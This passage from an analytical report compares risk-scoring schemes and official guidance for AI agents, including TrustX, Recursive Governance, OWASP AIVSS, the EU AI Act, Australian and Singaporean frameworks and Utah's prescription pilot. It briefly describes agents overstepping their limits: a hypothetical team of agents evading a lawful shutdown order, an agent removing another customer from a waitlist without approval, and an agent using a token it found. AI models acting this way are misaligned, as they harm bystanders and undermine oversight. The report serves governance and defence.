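The paper's example of a tool-using agent averages 2.08 and is in Tier 3 because it scores 3 for system reach and data egress. If it scored 1 on the other ten dimensions, its average would fall to 1.33, but it would still be in Tier 3. A decision-support system with an average of 1.42 is also in Tier 3 because it may handle regulated medical or financial data.

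A single judgement can therefore move a system by a whole tier. The paper's example of a transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, averages 1.25 and is in Tier 2, alongside a tool that autocompletes code. But it scores 1 for action authority, which the rubric reserves for systems that only read or advise. By the rubric's wording, it should score 3 on that dimension, which would put it in Tier 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same system differently.

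Both invented systems end up in Tier 3 under the worst-score rule, because nobody supervises either of them while it runs. The coding agent would stay there even if it scored 1 on the other eleven dimensions, so its container and its lack of access to anything valuable don't lower its rating. Averaging the scores instead can hide the pipeline's access to a bank account, because low scores on other dimensions offset it.

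Adding dimensions also pushes more systems into the top tier. If each of twelve dimensions had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, about 72% of systems would reach Tier 3. Real scores tend to rise together, so the true share would be lower. Still, four of the paper's seven examples are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1. Liu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that early warnings give developers time to add safeguards. But a company with nearly all its systems in the top tier still has to decide which to inspect first.

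### Recursive Governance: a weighted formula

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for financial institutions that multiplies two ratings and then adds a third:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, the greatest harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10. A is the degree of autonomy, from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. It measures human oversight, not control flow. T adds up points for the agent's tools, to a maximum of 20:

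| Type of tool | Points for each tool |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads from an outside service | 1 |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 |
| Makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers | 5 |

The highest possible score is 38. The tiers are numbered in the opposite order from TrustX's, so Tier 1 is the riskiest. It starts at 28.5, and Tier 3 covers scores below 15.2.

The invoice pipeline might get 10 for impact and 5 for autonomy. Its tools add up to 5.5 points, with 0.5 for reading the mailbox and 5 for paying, so R = 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 32.2, which is Tier 1. The contained coding agent also gets 5 for autonomy, but its impact might be 5, because a person decides whether to use its patch. Its tools also add up to 5.5 points, with 0.5 for reading files, 2.5 for editing them and 2.5 for running programs, so R = 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 17.2, which is Tier 2.

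That order matches the earlier estimates of expected harm, but it depends entirely on the impact rating, which the head of the business line assigns and the chief risk officer countersigns. Two reversible tools in a container get the same tool score as one tool that can transfer money out of the company.

The limit on tool points keeps an agent from ranking as high-risk just because it has many tools. One of the paper's invented agents only reads documents but has 60 tools for doing so. If its tool points were simply added to I × A, it would score 32 and rank near the top. Under the proposed formula, it scores 9.2 and falls in the lowest-risk tier. However, its tool score is still 20, compared with 13 for the agent that executes trades.

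Human oversight can be counted twice, because it can lower both impact and autonomy, which the formula multiplies. The trade-execution agent has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a total of 35.2. If a person had to approve each trade, autonomy would fall to 1 and the total to 11.2, which would move the agent from the riskiest tier to the safest. But the benchmark for an impact of 10 is a system that acts without human confirmation, so a reviewer might also lower impact to 5, which would reduce the total to 8.2.

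Such a large drop would be justified only if the approver caught nearly every bad trade, but the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts missed most of the dangerous commands. TrustX also records supervision twice, in its autonomy dimension and in its L1 to L5 levels, but this matters less because TrustX uses the worst score instead of adding the two together.

### Ranks are not quantities

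Ratings are ordinal scores, which give the order of the levels but not the distance between them, so a rating of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a rating of 2. Multiplying ratings looks natural because the expected-harm formula also multiplies, but that formula uses probabilities and sums of money.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) describes a scheme that multiplies four ratings:

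risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

*Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* rates each dimension from 1 to 4, multiplies the ratings, and counts a product of 25 or more as high risk. Raising one rating from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds a third, but nobody has measured how much risk either step adds. In the Alliance's examples, a low-risk content helper scores 1 and an agent that can change access rules on live systems scores 48. The agent is clearly more dangerous, but there is no reason to think it is 48 times as dangerous.

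Multiplying scores can even reverse the ranking of two systems when someone renumbers the levels without changing their order. Suppose one system scores 3 and 3 on two dimensions and another scores 4 and 2. Their products are 9 and 8, so the first is rated riskier. If experience showed that the top level was far worse than the one below it, and the company renumbered it from 4 to 10, the products would be 9 and 20. The second system would then be rated riskier, although neither system had changed.

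OWASP discusses this problem in the guide to AIVSS, its system for scoring security flaws in agents. AIVSS starts from CVSS, the software industry's standard severity score, which runs from 0 to 10, and closes part of the gap between that score and 10:

score = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × t] × m

F is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The multiplier t depends on whether attackers already have a working method, and m falls from 1 to 0.67 as protections improve. In one example, malware feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment. With a CVSS score of 6.9, an F of 7.5, a t of 0.97 and no effective protections, the result is 9.2, which is rated critical.

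OWASP tells users not to average these scores across flaws and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because the scores are ordinal. The same objection applies to F, which adds ten ordinal factors with equal weights, so an agent's long-term memory counts as much as its broad authority over cloud systems. The formula also caps the score of a flaw with strong protections at 6.7, or medium, however bad the flaw is. OWASP says the 0.67 is provisional and needs calibrating with data from real use.

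### Risk from combinations

In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) avoid giving agents a single autonomy level unless a deployment framework already defines one. They divide autonomy into at least five dimensions: how long the agent's task lasts, how many kinds of action it can take, how open its environment is, how much authority it has been delegated, and whether it can create other agents. They argue that risk comes from combinations of these. The contained coding agent works on long tasks and can take many kinds of action, but these become dangerous mainly when its operator opens the environment or delegates authority over a live system.

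Risk can also come from a combination of agents. Sahoo and Shenk analysed a hypothetical data centre run by five agents, where the government has lawfully ordered a workload to stop. No agent can restart it alone. But a scheduling agent can classify the workload as critical and create a standby copy that the order doesn't cover, and a second agent, whose job is to keep critical services running, can then start the copy. Sahoo and Shenk worked out by hand that the permissions in this one invented design would let 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents defeat the order. They didn't test whether real agents would do so.

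TrustX gives a team of agents the same tier as its highest-tier member. Agents with this much authority would probably rate high. But if a reviewer rated each of the five by whether it could defeat the order on its own, all five would pass, and so would the team.

Fixed conditions can deal with combinations that someone has anticipated. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile for deployed agents that has no overall score. It includes pass-or-fail requirements called "floors", and failing a safety floor blocks the profile however good the agent's average performance is. For a team of agents, the profile must also record what they can do together, such as when one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it.

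Hsu and colleagues also sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how reversible they are. On that dimension alone, they consider a fully autonomous agent that only reads data less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click. They add that sensitive data can raise the reading agent's risk considerably.

A condition can also be about autonomy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) moves systems at its two highest autonomy levels towards a stricter tier because autonomy "multiplies the consequence" of a misuse or malfunction. But the lower of those levels already includes delegated authority over external actions, so this condition is partly about permissions.

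### Has anyone checked the ratings?

Nobody appears to have tested any of these schemes against real incidents or against independent experts' rankings of the same systems. Liu and colleagues call their scores illustrative. Narayanan and Nagaraj ran a simulation with 17 invented agents. It tested how a failure spreads from one agent to others and whether a monitor detects changes in the agents' reasoning, but not whether agents with higher scores do more harm.

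An agent's risk label can depend on which scoring formula the reviewer uses. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) compared two formulas on the same agents. The formulas ranked the agents fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave the same risk label, out of five, only 46% of the time.

Fixed conditions seem to make ratings more stable. The maturity scheme of Naik and colleagues calculates a level from an agent's scores, then caps it if the agent fails a safety gate. When they varied the scheme's settings, the score-based level changed for a median of 9 of 30 repositories, but the final level changed for at most one, because the gates determined most of the results. A stable rating can still be wrong, and no independent expert panel has reviewed the list of features behind the scheme. Naik and colleagues propose testing whether agents that fail the gate commit more violations under attack than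 agents with the same scores that pass it.

Researchers could run a first test of a rating scheme against past incidents with fairly little effort. They could describe Cline's issue-sorting job and PocketOS's hosting set-up as they were before anything went wrong, mix them with similar systems that had no known incident, and ask people who don't know the outcomes to rate them all using the scheme. This would show whether the scheme gives higher ratings to the systems that failed, but not how often each kind of system fails.

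### Why use a single number anyway?

Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on one internal platform. A program can sort that many agents by score in seconds, whereas a committee could not compare all their detailed profiles. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends scores for comparing different kinds of products from different suppliers, and for letting low-risk trials go ahead quickly while reviewers concentrate on the rest.

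A crude score can also show that a system has changed. If the operator gave the contained coding agent live credentials, its Recursive Governance score would rise from 17.2 to about 34, assuming an impact of 10 and one new irreversible tool. The agent would move from Tier 2 to Tier 1, and the company could require a review before it touched the database. *AgentRiskBOM* recommends its own score for detecting such changes and for deciding what to examine first, but not for automatic certification.

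The score reflects improvements less well. Adding backups would make that irreversible tool reversible, but the total would fall by only one point unless the reviewer also lowered the impact rating. In the earlier example, backups cut the expected harm by about 90%.

*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that people need categories to make decisions but should build them on separate measurements. Doctors combine height and weight into the body mass index, and use thresholds of 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese". Lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the cut-off for a loan as the economy changes. A company that kept its agents' separate scores could move the boundary of a tier after an incident without reassessing every agent. Engin and Hand warn against moving boundaries too often, because people then can't tell which rules apply to them.

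A company can also use the total to choose which systems to review first, and a few fixed conditions to decide what may run unsupervised. Under such a condition, someone would have to approve the invoice pipeline's payments to new accounts, even if its total put it last in line for review.

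## What do laws and official guidance go by?

Unlike a company writing approval conditions for systems it knows, lawmakers and government agencies have to write rules for systems they have never seen. They must decide which systems a rule covers and what the operators of those systems must do. A system's autonomy often helps determine whether a rule covers it, but the duties and advice depend more on what the system is for, what it can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions.

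### The EU AI Act

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. An introductory passage excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The invoice pipeline would count as an AI system, because a model infers the payee and the amount, but Robodebt probably wouldn't.

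The Act's risk classes depend mostly on what a system is used for. The Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and puts other uses in a high-risk class with duties on testing, records and human oversight. The listed high-risk uses include screening job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness, and deciding whether to grant or reclaim public benefits. A model that scores each job applicant once is at the lowest level of Hugging Face's scale but is normally high-risk under the Act. If a government replaced Robodebt's averaging formula with a model, the scheme would probably move from outside the Act into the high-risk class, although its steps would stay just as fixed.

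The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying a company's suppliers or fixing bugs, so its high-risk duties would not apply to either of the two invented systems. This fits the list's purpose, which is to protect people's health, safety and rights rather than a company's finances.

Autonomy and reversibility do matter in the detailed rules. When the European Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to take into account how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. For systems already classed as high-risk, Article 14 requires oversight suited to their risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to stop it and to override or reverse its output. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behavior.

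Most duties for the listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

### What security agencies advise

Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States issued joint advice on agents in May 2026. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

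One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the invoice pipeline, but with an agent in charge. A company lets an agent handle purchasing, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, which lets the attacker change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent. The agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its task needs, checking that access at every request, and issuing credentials that expire when the job is done.

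The official guidance also gives some support to judging risk by a system's place on the scale. It advises developers to define explicit control flows that limit an agent's planning, and warns that more autonomy amplifies the effects of design flaws and poor oversight. For repetitive work, it suggests considering whether something other than an agent would be less risky.

Their advice on introducing agents is less convincing. They recommend a phased approach in which access and autonomy both increase. It would be safer to increase one at a time. If more autonomy doubles an agent's errors and more access makes each error five times as harmful, the expected harm rises tenfold. An operator who changed both at once would also struggle to tell which change had caused a problem.

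The agencies want operators to classify actions by their likely impact, their probability and how easily they can be undone, and to require approval where an error would do serious harm. An incident from August 2026 shows why. An agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they wanted, and then couldn't reverse the change, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. The user hadn't approved the removal, and the person who lost their place had no part in the conversation. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to keep a person involved.

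For outside input, the agencies recommend filters against prompt injection and more caution with less trusted sources. They say such controls can only partly reduce the risk.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for agents in January 2026 and revised it in May. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

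IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy. An agent that can read any file but change nothing has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. One that can browse the web and modify files, but needs approval at each step, has little autonomy and a large action-space.

IMDA then divides the sources of risk much as the expected-harm formula does. Autonomy, complex tasks and exposure to untrusted data make a failure more likely. Access to sensitive data, the ability to change things and the difficulty of undoing those changes make a failure worse. Connections to outside systems appear in both groups, because attackers can use them to get in and damage can spread through them.

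On these factors, the contained coding agent is more likely to fail, but the pipeline's failures would be worse. IMDA doesn't give weights for the factors, so a reviewer would still have to estimate which matters more. IMDA's idea of autonomy, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, combines how closely an agent must follow a set procedure with how often a person steps in.

The framework includes an example from Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

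| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with audits every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections, accounting updates | Diagnose the problem, then wait for an engineer's approval |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

Dayos sets autonomy separately for each kind of action, which is more useful than giving the whole agent one level. But none of its three questions covers who might have written the request. The company treats password resets as fully reversible. If an intruder using an employee's account obtained a new password, Dayos could change it again, but it couldn't get back the files the intruder had already copied.

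### Least privilege first

A wider group of researchers, companies and officials met in Singapore in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) includes a companion report with ten principles for managing agents. The first is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs and adjusting it as the task changes. Casper, Mindermann and their co-authors find more agreement on this principle than on most of the others, but note that it is "not yet an enforceable regulation".

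Casper and Mindermann also describe an initiative on standards for agents that NIST, the American standards institute, started in 2026. In earlier work on hijacked agents, NIST concluded that tests have to keep changing to cover new attacks.

The main official documents treat the four properties as follows.

| | Autonomy | Permissions | Reversibility | Outside input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In the definition, and a factor in oversight | No general limit on tools | A factor in listing new uses | High-risk systems must resist tampering |
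| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Increase in phases | Minimum access, checked at each request | Approval for actions that are hard to undo | Filters, and caution about sources |
| IMDA | Makes failure more likely | Make failure worse | Approval for irreversible actions | Makes failure more likely |
| Casper and Mindermann | A factor in deciding on release | The first principle | Ways to roll back actions | Repeated testing against attacks |

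Apart from the EU AI Act, these documents are about agents, so an operator may never apply them to a fixed pipeline. IMDA lists payments among the actions that should need a person's approval, but its framework is for systems that do some independent planning over several steps, and the invoice pipeline does none. Its operator could conclude from the title that the advice doesn't apply and keep paying strangers without approval. The NCSC's warning about prompt injection would still apply, since it concerns language models generally.

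### Prescriptions in Utah

A regulator in Utah has let an AI system work more independently without expanding the tasks it may do. In a state-approved pilot, an AI from the health technology company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions but can't start new treatments. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can act alone, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Because the count is separate for each class, good results with one kind of drug don't let the AI renew another unsupervised. After that, the pilot samples about 10% of prescriptions at random for a safety review. If ten of these later renewals contained errors, a 10% sample would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

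The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also limits the pilot to 12 months unless the state renews it. Despite these safeguards, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

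A regulator could treat new prescriptions similarly. For example, a state could let an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, with physicians reducing their involvement in three stages.

| Patients | What physicians do | What the AI may prescribe |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription beforehand | A short list of topical treatments |
| Up to the 500th | Review decisions afterwards | The same list |
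| After that | Check a weekly sample | The same list |

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the system moves from roughly L4, where a person approves its actions, to L5, where people only observe. This schedule concerns approval rather than control flow, so physicians would approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions whether the AI's developer used a fixed program or a free-running agent.

The short list limits the harm from a bad decision at every stage. However badly the AI misjudges a patient, it can't prescribe oral isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, because it isn't a topical treatment. The list also limits what someone could gain by lying to the system. It offers less protection against a missed diagnosis, because even a harmless cream could delay the right treatment if a patient's spots are a sign of another illness.

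The early reviews can reveal common errors but not rare ones. Suppose physicians recognise every serious error they see and each patient has one prescription.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing at least one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing at least one in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without a serious error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6% (both are 95% confidence limits). At 0.6%, a service that treated 10,000 patients would make about 60 serious errors. That may be tolerable for creams that patients can stop using, but not for drugs that can do permanent damage, so the same review schedule would justify less independence if the list of treatments were longer.

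### Would autonomy certificates help?

Utah's officials negotiated terms for one product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, proposes certificates that would work for many more agents, because an independent body would check each agent against a common scale.

A developer would submit a working agent along with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent operates at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. A certifying body, which could be a government institute, a charity or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. Other developers and agents could then read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

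A regulator could use a certificate to learn the least human involvement to expect and to help decide what to test. Inspectors could concentrate on whether an agent certified at L2 or L3 asks for help at the right moments, and examine long-term planning more closely in one certified at L4 or L5.

The weakness of certification is that, after the tests, somebody has to notice any change to an agent's tools or environment that could invalidate its certificate. At PocketOS, the agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file, and its developer would have had no reason to apply for a new certificate beforehand. A credential can also become more powerful without any change to the agent. If the bank raised the invoice pipeline's daily payment limit from £10,000 to £1 million, the model, the prompts and the `pay` function would stay the same.

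Even prompt renewal might not help. Suppose the operator of the coding agent gives it live database credentials and reports the change. The agent stays at L5, the highest level, so it still meets the requirement to behave at L5 or below, as any agent would. The body could renew the certificate correctly even though the expected harm had risen from £100 to £25,090 a month. The body would need a separate test of what the agent can now damage.

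Existing security advice suggests a partial remedy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to prove that they run approved, unmodified code, and want operators to check authority at each request. If the certificate listed permissions as well as a level, a bank or hosting company could add it to that check and refuse any request outside those permissions. This would catch a stolen or forgotten token, but not a payment within the permissions that went to the wrong person.

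### Why rule-makers may still want a level

After an accident, a court may need to know who could have prevented it. If an employee approved an agent's deletion of a database, the employer may ask why. If the agent ran at L5, nobody approved the deletion, so the employer would instead question whoever decided to run it at that level. Similarly, under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is in control.

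When a court decides who is responsible for an accident, the system's level of autonomy at the time matters more than the highest level on its certificate. Because the level of a product like Claude Code depends on the user's settings, the court would need records of which mode was on and who approved what. The EU AI Act already requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. But even an accurate log can make a person look more responsible than they were. In Michigan, for example, staff made some of the fraud findings themselves, but they had to follow the same rules as the computer.

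A system's level of autonomy can also trigger a duty to have someone available. Casper and Mindermann report that a Chinese safety framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous operations. Such a rule makes sense whatever the system's permissions, because a stop button only works if someone is there to press it.

The level doesn't show which actions that person should check. IMDA accepts that people can't watch every step at scale, and recommends requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they respond, since someone who approves everything within a second is probably not reading the requests. If the invoice pipeline's operator spent three minutes checking each of its 10,000 monthly payments, the checks would take 500 hours a month. If 2% of the invoices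 had new or changed account details, checking only those would take 10 hours.
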